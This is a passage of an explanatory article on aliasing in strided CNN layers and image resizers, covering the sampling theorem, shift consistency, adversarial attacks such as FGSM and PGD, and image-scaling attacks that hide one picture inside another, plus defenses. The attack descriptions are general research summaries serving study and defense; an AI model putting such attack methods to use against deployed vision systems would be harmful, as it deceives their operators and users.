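# Aliasing from strided downsampling and the sensitivity of image classifiers to small shifts and fine detail

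## How sampling, stride and aliasing work

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "otter" or "teapot". The dominant design has long been the convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of layers that slide small filters over their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The resulting grids of numbers are called feature maps. Keeping every map at full size would take a lot of memory and computation, so designers shrink the maps at several points in the stack. Usually they keep every second value in each direction and discard the rest. The step from one kept value to the next is the stride.

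Discarding values in this way is safe only under a condition that engineers worked out in the first half of the twentieth century. When the condition fails, fine detail shows up as coarse structure that was never in the picture, an effect called aliasing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of wheels in films that appear to spin backwards because the frame rate is too low. In a classifier, moving the photograph by a single pixel can change the false structure, and sometimes the predicted label changes with it. Some researchers also suspect that aliasing makes classifiers easier to fool deliberately. However, stability under small shifts and resistance to deliberate attack are different properties, and a network can gain one without the other.

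### Waves, samples and the Nyquist frequency

The brightness values along any row of pixels in a grey photograph equal a sum of waves, each with a frequency (how many cycles fit across the row), an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The discrete Fourier transform finds these waves. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, note that the correspondence is one to one, so the waves are enough to rebuild the row exactly. In a whole image, each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Low-frequency waves carry broad shading, such as a sky brighter than the ground below it, while high-frequency waves carry sharp edges, the weave of a cloth and most of the speckle.

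Shannon (1949) showed in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* that if a function contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, its values at points 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely. This result is now known as the sampling theorem, and the spacing gives two samples per cycle of the highest frequency. Shannon's intuitive reason was that such a function cannot change to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. The proof uses the spectrum, which describes how much of each frequency the function contains. The sample values are the coefficients of a series that describes the spectrum, so they determine the spectrum and therefore the function. Shannon called the result "common knowledge in the communication art". Ferreira and Higgins (2011), in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*, name five people (Nyquist, Kotel'nikov,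 Shannon, Someya and Raabe) who established the principle between 1928 and 1949, virtually independently of one another.

An image's pixel grid fixes its sampling rate, and the sampling theorem limits the frequencies that the grid can represent. This limit, the Nyquist frequency, is half the sampling rate. With one sample per pixel, it is half a cycle per pixel, a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Keeping only every second pixel lowers the limit to a quarter of a cycle per original pixel, so the finest pattern the new grid can represent repeats every four original pixels. The new grid cannot correctly represent frequencies between these two limits.

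The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for recovering a signal. Ribeiro and Schön point out that a signal sampled below the Nyquist rate can sometimes be recovered if it is sparse, meaning that it can be described with few components. Aliasing makes waves ambiguous, but whether this does lasting harm depends on what other information is available to tell them apart.

### A row of eight pixels

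A simple example is a row of values that alternates between +1 and −1. Its average is zero, and from a distance it would look evenly grey.

| Row of pixels | Stride 2 alone | Average each pixel with its neighbour, then stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 | +1 +1 +1 +1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 (one-pixel shift) | −1 −1 −1 −1 | 0 0 0 0 |

Stride 2 alone turns the stripes into an even bright row. After a shift of one pixel, which nobody would notice in a photograph, the same operation gives an even dark row. The finest possible detail has become uniform shading, and only the position of the stripes determines whether it is bright or dark.

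Averaging neighbours before downsampling is a crude low-pass filter, an operation that weakens high frequencies and keeps low ones. It gives zero in both positions, which is the correct average brightness. The filter prevents the false pattern by removing the stripes themselves, so a striped row and a plain grey row become identical after downsampling. If the stripes distinguished one class from another, the classifier can no longer use them.

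### The folding formula

The example is one case of a general rule. Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves it for any whole-number stride; for stride 2 and a row of N pixels it reads

X'[k] = (X[k] + X[k+N/2]) / 2

Here X[k] is a complex number that records the amplitude and phase of the wave with k cycles across the row, and X'[k] is the same quantity for the shortened row, with k running from 0 to N/2 − 1. When k is below N/4, X[k] describes the wave that belongs at that frequency on the coarse grid, and X[k+N/2] describes the alias. Above N/4 the two swap roles, because the upper half of a Fourier transform mirrors the lower half. Waves k and k+N/2 agree at every even position and have opposite signs at every odd one. Stride 2 keeps only the even positions, where the two waves are identical, so their contributions add.

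In a row of eight pixels, for example, a cosine with three cycles and a cosine with one cycle both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at the even positions. Three cycles is above the new limit of two, so the wave folds back to one cycle. DSPRelated's *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, which gives the same proof, adds a numerical check with the row 1, 2, 3, 4. Keeping the first and third values gives 1, 3, whose transform is 4, −2. The transform of the full row is 10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i, and folding it gives the same two values, (10 − 2)/2 = 4 and (−2+2i − 2−2i)/2 = −2.

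The formula also explains why shifts cause trouble. Moving a row sideways by one pixel changes only the phase of each wave. The phase factor for wave k+N/2 is −1 times the factor for wave k, so the coarse grid holds half the sum of the two components before the shift and, apart from a phase they share, half their difference after it. If the high-frequency component is zero, the coarse row merely moves. If the two components are equally strong, they may reinforce each other in one position and cancel completely in the next. The striped row is the extreme case because it has only a high-frequency component.

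In two dimensions more frequencies collide. For stride r, Ribeiro and Schön divide the transform of the full image into r by r equal blocks, written X^(i,j), and the transform of the subsampled image is their average, entry by entry:

X' = (1/r²) × the sum of X^(i,j) over all i and j from 1 to r

Each entry on the coarse grid thus mixes r² frequencies (four at stride 2, sixteen at stride 4), only one of which belongs there. To avoid this mixing, the image must have almost nothing outside the low frequency band that the coarse grid can represent. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) state this condition in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*. Their networks produce maps of the pixels that contributed to a diagnosis, and strided layers that violated the condition left a visible grid pattern across those maps.

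### Strided layers as dense operations followed by subsampling

Real networks usually subsample inside a convolution or pooling layer rather than directly on the image, which makes the subsampling easy to overlook. Both kinds of layer have the same two-part structure.

As Arya and colleagues explain, a convolution with stride d gives the same output as computing an ordinary convolution at every position and then keeping every d-th value. Software computes only the values that will be kept, which saves work without changing the output. Max pooling, which replaces a small window of values with the largest one, can be split into two similar steps. In Zhang's notation, max pooling with window k and stride s is Subsample_s applied after Max_k, where Max_k takes the maximum around every position.

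In Zhang's example, max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. This change comes entirely from the subsampling. Taking the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 (with the last pixel wrapping round to the first), and when the input shifts, this longer row shifts with it but is otherwise unchanged. Subsampling then keeps every second value, so the original input gives the values at even positions (counting from zero) and the shifted input gives those at odd positions.

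*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) separates two closely linked causes of the inconsistency: aliasing, and the sampling grid landing on different points of a shifted input. The two causes suggest different fixes. A designer can filter the dense feature map before sampling it, so that every possible grid gives a similar result, or can make the grid move with the image.

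Early networks had a simple filter built in. LeCun's digit-reading networks of around 1990 used average pooling, which takes the mean of each window and so amounts to a blur followed by subsampling. Max pooling replaced it because it gave better recognition performance, as shown in a 2010 comparison by Scherer, Müller and Behnke that is cited by Zhang and by Ribeiro and Schön. Strided convolution then took over much of the downsampling. It combines filtering and shrinking in one layer, and at stride 2 it computes only a quarter as many outputs as at stride 1. The ResNets that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) shrink their maps mainly "directly by convolutional layers that have a stride of 2". Neither max pooling nor strided convolution is guaranteed to prevent aliasing.

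A convolution can in principle learn to blur and so supply the missing filter, but Ribeiro and Schön found that a 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had not learned to prevent aliasing. They compared the spectrum immediately before and after each of the network's seven downsampling points, and counted a frequency as contributing if it exceeded a tenth of the largest entry. Roughly half of the components were aliased, and most of those combined several frequencies.

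Yet the same paper reports that networks can work around aliasing. Small ResNets were trained to sort 32-by-32 wave patterns into 400 frequency classes, a task that aliasing should severely disrupt. The ResNets, which downsample twice, beat fully connected networks that never downsample. One 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its intermediate components were aliased. Adding channels (more feature maps per layer) helped when the patterns were noisy, but adding depth did not. The paper's hypothesis is that the channels are redundant, so later layers can combine several maps to recover information missing from any single one. This is plausible for clean synthetic waves and is a reason not to equate aliasing with lost information, but it doesn't guarantee that the recovery will give the same result after a shift.

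### How far common networks shrink an image

The strides of successive layers multiply. The 50-layer ResNet, a common test case in this field, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and halves its width and height five times, as the layer table in He and colleagues shows, so its total stride is 32.

| Stage | Where the shrinking happens | Grid afterwards | Total stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 224 × 224 | 1 |
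| conv1 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 |
| conv2 | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 |
| conv3 | first block, stride 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 |
| conv4 | first block, stride 2 | 14 × 14 | 16 |
| conv5 | first block, stride 2 | 7 × 7 | 32 |

Neighbouring values on the last grid correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the input image. The network can still detect fine texture because early filters convert it into response strength, which may vary slowly across the image even where the texture varies quickly. The Nyquist limit applies to each feature map when it is subsampled, so aliasing depends more on the frequencies in that map than on those in the photograph.

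Other well-known designs reach the same total reduction in different ways. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, begins with a convolution of stride 4 and continues with three max-pooling layers; VGG-19, from 2014, has five max-pooling layers, according to the layer lists in slides by He and colleagues. MobileNet-v2 uses five strided convolutions. In Zhang's tally, only DenseNet kept average pooling, which it uses for three of its five reductions.

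Some of these steps do no filtering. ResNet blocks have a shortcut that carries their input around the main layers, and when a block shrinks the map, the shortcut must shrink it too. *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023) lists one such shortcut in the 18-layer ResNet, a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 that takes a map from 64 by 64 to 32 by 32. A 1×1 filter only combines channels at a single position, so it cannot blur. In the deeper ResNets, the main path also differs between implementations, so two networks with the same name can alias differently. The documentation of MMDetection, an open-source library for object detection, offers a "pytorch" style with the stride in the 3×3 convolution and a "caffe" style with the stride in the 1×1 convolution before it. In the caffe style, the main path and the shortcut both read the same one position in four, so the other three quarters of the map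 never reach the next stage.

A ResNet ends by averaging each channel over the whole 7 by 7 grid. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) show when this average stays the same as the image shifts. If every layer has stride 1, shifting the image shifts the feature map, and the sum over the map doesn't change, ignoring the borders. With subsampling, the sum still doesn't change if the map is "shiftable", meaning that each value r(x) in the map before subsampling can be linearly interpolated from the kept values r(x_i), using weights B(x − x_i). Summing over all x then gives a constant times the sum of the kept values, so the total over the coarse grid is proportional to the total over the fine one, which does not depend on position. By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable exactly when it has no frequencies above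 the new Nyquist limit.

They illustrate the failure with a part detector, say for an eye, that responds only when the eye is at the exact centre of its window. At stride 2, the detector responds if the eye is on an even pixel but not if it is on an odd one. A detector with a broader response would respond in both cases, and its total would stay steady. Stride therefore makes the final average depend on the eye's position only when the responses are sharp. Blurring the photograph alone does not fix the problem, because the nonlinear functions between layers can create new high frequencies.

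### Measuring steadiness under shifts

A layer or network is shift-equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the corresponding amount, so that F(Shift(X)) = Shift(F(X)). Zhang first enlarges the feature map F(X) to the size of the image so that the two shifts match. A layer or network is shift-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged, so that F(Shift(X)) = F(X). *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) associates invariance with classification and equivariance with other tasks. For example, the label "otter" should stay the same when the otter moves within the image, but an outline of the otter should move with it.

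Subsampled networks usually satisfy these definitions only for certain shifts. Zhang calls a network periodic-N equivariant if equivariance holds for shifts by multiples of N pixels. In a VGG network trained on small images, he found that every layer before the first subsampling was perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance held only for even shifts, and each later subsampling doubled N. With a total stride of 32, exact equivariance holds for one in 1,024 (32²) shifts. Azulay and Weiss give a factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a deeper network, which reduces this to one in 3,600.

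Exact equality is too strict a test for a working classifier, so researchers measure how often the answer changes. Shift consistency is the share of images that receive the same predicted class under two different shifts, which Zhang draws at random. Azulay and Weiss instead report the probability that the top prediction changes after a one-pixel shift. They also report the mean absolute change in the probability that the network assigned to its original top class. This second measure is useful because a small change in probability can flip the label when two classes are almost tied. None of these measures uses the correct answer, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 100% on consistency, and the score means little without accuracy.

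Any shift test must also specify what happens at the border, because an image that moves to the right loses a strip on one side and leaves a gap on the other. One solution is a circular shift, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. No information enters or leaves, so any change in the output comes from the network. Zhang used this method for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and made the convolutions wrap as well. The drawback is that real photographs do not wrap. For ImageNet, he instead took two slightly displaced crops from a larger picture. This is closer to how people train and test such networks, but the second crop includes a few pixels that the first does not, so a change of label may occasionally be reasonable.

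The type of shift used in a test can determine which method appears perfect. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a paper on vision transformers (a newer design that cuts images into patches), observes that methods that adapt the sampling grid stay perfectly consistent under whole-pixel circular shifts, while filtering against aliasing also helps with shifts by a fraction of a pixel. A camera that moves slightly between two frames produces fractional shifts and brings new content in at the edges, so a perfect score on circular shifts is weaker evidence of consistency in that case than it may seem.

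### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

A one-pixel shift is the same for every image and is not chosen to make the model fail. Azulay and Weiss stress that this distinguishes their tests from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For each image, the attacker searches for a change v, within a size limit ε, that raises the model's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) as much as possible.

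There are two common ways to measure that size. An L-infinity limit caps the change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, a frequent choice for small images, all the colour values can change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An L2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by ε gives an L-infinity size of ε but an L2 size of about 388ε, so the two limits are not interchangeable.

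FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the standard attack that needs the least computation. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. It works well to the extent that the loss is close to linear over that distance.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back inside the limit if the step took it outside. Ribeiro and Schön used 100 steps with a maximum size of 2.5ε/100, so the steps could cover up to two and a half times the permitted distance, which left room for the attack to change direction. PGD finds failures that FGSM misses, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak evidence that a model is robust.

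Even PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness, such as a badly chosen step size or uninformative gradients. AutoAttack reduces that risk by running a fixed set of four attacks that need little tuning. Three use gradients, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step the developer attacks the current model, typically with PGD or the less compute-intensive FGSM, and then updates the model to classify the attacked images correctly. Recomputing the attack as the model changes multiplies the compute needed for training, and the resulting models are usually less accurate on unaltered images.

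## Images that people and a downsampler read differently

Software usually resizes a photograph before a classifier processes it. VGG19 and ResNet take images of 224 by 224 pixels and Inception V3 takes 299 by 299, while most photographs are larger. Resizing is the simplest place to study aliasing because the filter is a fixed formula with no learned parameters, so anyone can work out which pixels affect the result.

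Even systems with their own cameras often need to resize images. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked at the cameras that NVIDIA recommended for its sample self-driving models. The models took 200-by-66-pixel images, and none of the cameras produced that size.

### How a resizer skips most of a photograph

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains that resizing has the same structure as a strided layer. Shrinking a row of n pixels to n' pixels gives a reduction factor β = n/n'. For output pixel p, the software centres a window, called the kernel, at position p × β in the original row and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. β is therefore the stride, although it need not be a whole number. The kernel width σ is the number of original pixels it spans.

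If the stride is larger than the kernel's width, some pixels fall between the windows and don't affect the output. In one example, a kernel of width two moves along nine pixels. The first output value is the average of pixels three and four, and the second is a copy of pixel seven. The other six pixels can take any value without changing the output.

For a square image, the share r of pixels that the resizer uses obeys

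r ≤ (σ/β)²

because each output pixel draws on at most σ² original pixels and stands for β² of them. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel per window, so σ is 1. At a reduction factor of 10 it reads one pixel in 100. A photograph of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels contains about five million pixels, and the classifier's 224-by-224 input then depends on about 50,000 of them.

More elaborate methods, such as bilinear and bicubic scaling, have wider kernels, but these are not always wide enough. Both methods estimate the brightness at a point between known pixels, which is enough for enlarging a picture. When a picture shrinks tenfold in width and height, each output pixel has to represent a block of 100 original pixels, and an estimate at one point can miss most of them. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three imaging libraries and found that some widened the kernel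 as the reduction factor grew, while others left it fixed. The table applies their findings to a factor of 10.

| Method | Kernel width in OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Largest share of pixels used | Kernel width in Pillow 6.0 | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4% | 20 | all |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16% | 40 | all |
| Lanczos (OpenCV and Pillow only) | 8 | 64% | 60 | all |
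| Area averaging | 10 | all | 10 | all |

The word "bilinear" therefore covers two different operations. Bilinear scaling was the default in the neural-network frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch, but PyTorch used Pillow's version, which reads the whole image. A developer who called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default. The same trained network could therefore receive different inputs from the same file, depending on which library loaded the file.

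A small shift can change every pixel in the output of nearest-neighbour scaling. When an image is shrunk by a factor of 10 in each direction, there are 100 possible sampling grids, each producing a small image from a different set of pixels. In an ordinary photograph, these 100 images look much alike only because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Neighbouring pixels need not be similar, however. Xiao and colleagues showed that someone who knows how a system resizes images can make a picture that looks like a sheep to people but becomes a picture of a wolf when the system shrinks it. Nearly all the default resizers they examined in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were vulnerable, as were image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Quiring and colleagues call the attack "targeted aliasing" because the altered pixels form a high-frequency pattern that matches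 the resizer's sampling rate.

In an image-scaling attack, the model may classify its input correctly, whereas an adversarial example causes it to misclassify the image it receives. The downsampled image is a picture of a wolf, and "wolf" is the right label for it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that these attacks would succeed even against a network that resisted adversarial examples. A better resizer also does not protect against adversarial changes that remain after resizing.

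Aliasing in a resizer can make a classifier less accurate even when the classifier doesn't recognise the hidden picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports a test in which attack images prepared for Inception's input size were given to a VGG network, which resizes images to different dimensions. VGG almost never returned the hidden picture's label, but it became worse at recognising the visible picture. The paper adds that sparse sampling also produces artefacts in ordinary images, which is why programmers developed anti-aliasing for resizers long before anyone thought of attacks.

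In August 2020, Quiring and colleagues' university said that nobody had yet reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) later showed that the same mismatch affected several deployed AI systems that shrink large images before passing them to a model.

### Kernels that cover the whole image

Xiao and colleagues suggested several countermeasures. A system could refuse images that are not already the right size, which suits a fixed sensor but not a website that accepts uploads. It could delete random rows or columns before resizing, so that nobody can predict which pixels the resizer will use. It could also compare the image before and after resizing. In one example, the similarity between the two brightness histograms was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for a manipulated one. Quiring and colleagues objected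 that detection alone leaves a system with rejected inputs to handle, and they looked for a resizer without the weakness.

Their ideal resizer meets two conditions. The kernel must be at least as wide as the stride (σ ≥ β), so that every pixel is used, and it must weight all its pixels equally, so that no small group dominates. Area averaging, which replaces each block with its mean, meets both. Averaging two neighbours before applying stride 2, which turned the striped row into an even grey, is the same operation on a smaller scale. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels meet only the first condition. Their heavy overlap compensates for this, because a change meant for one output pixel also disturbs its neighbours.

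Quiring and colleagues tested the resizers on ImageNet photographs, using a VGG19 classifier and reduction factors between 2 and 10. They checked whether the classifier gave the hidden picture's label and whether people failed to notice that picture. The attack almost always fooled the classifier, even against Pillow, where the lowest success rate was 87%. In a study with 36 participants, people missed the manipulation in most images aimed at OpenCV and TensorFlow once the reduction factor exceeded five, but they always spotted it in images aimed at Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

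Area averaging gave the same kind of protection. Attackers who knew about it could still control what the classifier received in every case, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the hidden picture became visible. For most images, one form of this attack had to change around half of the pixels. The defence works by making any picture hidden for the model visible to people too, which is enough because the attack depends on people not noticing it.

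Reading every pixel with a wide kernel takes longer, and weighting the pixels equally can blur away structure that a classifier needs. Traces of a manipulation can also remain as noise after averaging, and the classifier then sometimes gives a label that belongs to neither picture. For cases where this matters, Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image before resizing. The repair replaces each pixel that the resizer will use with the median of the surrounding pixels that it won't use. With this step, the classifier recovered the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the manipulated images and kept it for about 99% of ordinary ones. The running time grows with the square of the reduction factor, but in their tests the repair was almost ten times faster than one pass through VGG19.

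Area averaging is not a perfect anti-aliasing filter, though. Averaging each pair of pixels reduces the earlier wave of three cycles across eight pixels to 38% of its amplitude, and stride 2 still aliases what remains to a lower frequency. This hardly matters for hidden pictures, where the aim is for every pixel to contribute to the output, but it matters more when the output should stay steady as the image shifts.

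### A faint pattern and a strided edge filter

A similar mismatch can arise inside a layer. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) illustrate it with a toy system that measures the horizontal gradient of an image (how quickly brightness changes from left to right) and keeps only the values at even rows and columns. They add a fine pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale (an ε of 16/255). In their figure, the altered photograph looks like the original, but the system's output looks completely different.

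Suppose that a faint striped pattern on a plain grey area makes the pixels alternate between 16 steps above the grey and 16 steps below it. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour then gives −32, +32, −32, +32 and so on. These values are large, but they cancel over any small area. At stride 2, the output is −32 everywhere. A real surface would produce that output only if it darkened from white to black in about eight pixels, yet this area is flat on average.

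The Fourier transforms in the paper's appendix show the same effect. In the input, the added pattern is at the edges of the spectrum, far from the low and middle frequencies that make up most of the photograph. Subsampling folds the pattern into the middle, where it overlaps with the photograph. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba add that an attacker can also change the pixels that subsampling discards, making the pattern less noticeable without affecting the pixels that remain.

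The system is deliberately simple. Its designers chose the filter, and anyone can calculate in advance which pattern will disturb it. A trained network has many filters and several strides. Aliasing can amplify a faint pattern, but this does not prove that real attacks depend on aliasing. The paper also tests whether anti-aliasing can defend trained networks, which is a separate question.

It also claims that the pattern's high frequency makes it "invisible" to the human eye. If so, people would avoid this kind of error because their eyes remove fine detail before sampling, as a well-designed downsampler does. Vision science supports part of this account.

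### Blur and sampling in the eye

Vision researchers measure fine detail in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The unit is useful because it accounts for viewing distance. The same picture has more cycles per degree when the viewer steps back.

The eye blurs an image before sampling it. *Resolution limit of the eye* attributes this blur to light scattering in the eye's internal tissues, imperfect focusing by the lens and cornea, and diffraction at the pupil, which sets an upper limit on the frequencies that can pass. The blurred image then falls on a sampling grid of cones, the light-sensitive cells used for daylight vision.

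Cones are packed most densely in the fovea, the small central area that people point at whatever they look at. *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length* treats them as a hexagonal grid, in which the distance between rows determines the highest frequency the cones can pass on without aliasing. At peak density, this limit ranged from 59 to 74 cycles per degree across the eyes studied and averaged 65. At that average, neighbouring cones are about half a minute of arc apart.

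In the fovea, the eye's optics act roughly as the blur filter that strided layers usually lack. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* summarises earlier work in which the highest frequency that the optics let through roughly matched the sampling limit of the cones. The optics usually limit foveal resolution in normal eyes, according to *Visual Function and Cortical Organization in Carriers of Blue Cone Monochromacy*, a study of carriers of an inherited cone disorder.

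Researchers can show what this filter prevents by using interference fringes to put a fine striped pattern directly on the retina, where the optics cannot blur it. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* reports that people detected patterns of up to 200 cycles per degree, about three times the sampling limit, but did not see them correctly. In the fovea, some described "zebra stripes" and others something like two-dimensional noise. *Sub-cone visual acuity can be achieved with less than 1 arcmin retinal slip* gives a lower ceiling for detecting line patterns, 90 to 100 cycles per degree, but this is still well above what the cones can represent. The folding rule explains why such patterns remain visible. On a regular grid with a limit of 65 cycles per degree, a pattern of 100 would appear at about 30, which is coarse enough to see.

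The match does not hold away from the fovea. *Myopia control and modulation transfer functions for multisegment spectacle lenses* collects measurements by Thibos and others showing that people can resolve only 2 to 3 cycles per degree about 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. In that paper's own calculations for an eye behind an ordinary spectacle lens, the optics first lose all contrast at about 3 cycles per degree for one orientation of stripes and about 10 for the other. In ordinary viewing, the retina therefore receives some detail that people may detect but cannot resolve. When experimenters bypassed the optics, people shown fine vertical stripes in the periphery sometimes saw horizontal ones. The cones there are also less regularly spaced than in the fovea, and an irregular grid tends to scatter an aliased wave over many frequencies, so it looks more like noise than a clean false pattern.

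The eye also samples an object more than once. In *Sub-cone visual acuity can be achieved with less than 1 arcmin retinal slip*, participants identified the orientation of a small letter E while the researchers tracked the retina and corrected the eye's optical errors. When the letter appeared for just 3 milliseconds, too briefly to move across the retina, the smallest letter participants could read matched the limit set by their own cones. With longer exposures, all but one participant beat that limit, and 80 milliseconds could be enough. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* also found finer acuity than cone spacing alone would allow, with an average threshold of 24 seconds of arc. Small movements apparently help because the cones sample the same object at several different positions. A classifier that processes one photograph gets a single set of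 samples, and a shift replaces that set with another.

### How much of the aliased detail people can see

If a 224-pixel image fills 10 degrees of the visual field, about the width of a fist at arm's length, these figures imply that the eye does not filter out the detail that a network aliases. The image has 22.4 pixels per degree, so its finest possible pattern, stripes one pixel wide, has about 11 cycles per degree. The cones in the fovea can represent frequencies more than five times as high, and the eye's optics blur the stripes only a little. The stripes would reach 60 cycles per degree only if the viewer moved back until the whole image was less than 2 degrees wide, about the width of a thumb at arm's length.

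A network's resolution limits are far lower than a person's. The five successive grids of the 50-layer ResNet can represent at most 56, 28, 14, 7 and 3.5 cycles across the image. At the same viewing distance, these limits range from 5.6 down to 0.35 cycles per degree. A person can easily see almost every pattern in the photograph that is too fine for the final grid. The comparison is rough because the later grids sample feature maps rather than the photograph, but it does show that people can see detail in the aliased band.

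Optical blur matters more when people view a large photograph before it is resized. If the photograph is 2,240 pixels wide and fills 10 degrees of the visual field, its finest stripes have 112 cycles per degree, too fine for either the eye's optics or its cones to resolve. The eye then averages neighbouring pixels much as area averaging does, so altering one pixel in 100 changes the local average by at most 1% of the brightness range. A nearest-neighbour resizer that samples the altered pixel keeps the whole change. Optical blur therefore explains fairly well why people miss pictures hidden in large images, but it poorly explains why they miss faint patterns added to an image already at the classifier's input size.

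Contrast better explains the second kind of image. Stripes 16 steps above and below a middle grey have a contrast of about an eighth. A careful viewer at a screen would probably notice them on a plain wall, but fur or gravel would hide them much better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba support their claim of invisibility with a figure, not a test on viewers. Xiao and colleagues observe that single pixels can reveal a manipulation when the contrast is high enough, for instance when dark dots are scattered over a white picture.

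People can also see a pattern and ignore it. Slight graininess doesn't stop anyone from recognising an otter, because the outline, face and broad shading remain. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba note that natural images consist almost entirely of low and middle frequencies, so someone who disregards the finest detail loses little. A filter in front of the network reproduces this behaviour only in part, because a person can ignore the weave of a cloth when naming the garment and examine it when asked about the fabric, while a filter would remove it either way.

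### Judging slightly shifted pairs

Researchers often call small shifts imperceptible. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice them. They cut 256-by-256 patches from 50 photographs and paired each with a second patch from the same photograph, shifted by 0 to 9 pixels. Participants viewed each pair side by side and judged whether the two patches were the same. The analysis excludes two participants who failed a reliability check, leaving 30 people and 150 responses for each size of shift.

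| Shift in pixels | Pairs judged "the same" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% |
| 3 | 34.7% |
| 5 | 26.7% |
| 9 | 10.0% |

A one-pixel shift is hard to see, but people sometimes notice it. Participants called 19.3% of pairs with a one-pixel shift different, compared with 6.7% of identical pairs. With a two-pixel shift, the figure rose to 44%. These rates probably overstate what people notice in everyday viewing, since the researchers had told participants that the patches might be shifted. Each shifted patch also gained a strip of new content along one edge, which may have made some shifts easier to detect.

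Noticing a shift did not seem to affect people's other judgements. In a separate example, Ghildyal and Liu asked viewers which of two distorted images looked more like a reference image, then shifted both distorted images by one pixel and asked again. No viewer changed their answer, but LPIPS, a widely used similarity measure that compares images using a neural network's feature maps, reversed its ranking. Across a larger collection of 256-pixel images, a one-pixel shift reversed LPIPS's ranking in 2.8% of cases.

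The researchers had warned participants about the shifts because people in a pilot study were confused when asked simply whether two pictures looked the same. Many wondered whether the question was about the objects in the pictures. A classifier's task is closer to identifying the objects, and an otter should get the same label whether or not people can see that it has moved by two pixels.

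## One-pixel shifts that change a classifier's answer

Azulay and Weiss found photographs for which the 134-layer network InceptionResNetV2 lost most of its confidence in the right class when the image moved by one pixel or the object grew by one pixel. In a video of an otter, a barely visible change of posture between frames had the same effect. Convolution and data augmentation should both have prevented this. In the 1980s Fukushima, whose neocognitron influenced later CNNs, argued that a network made entirely of convolutional layers would respond in the same way wherever a pattern appeared. In data augmentation, developers train a network on randomly placed and resized crops of each photograph, so that the training images show the same object at many positions.

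### Four ways to move an image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss measured how common the failures were in six pretrained networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. They tested each network on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, under four protocols.

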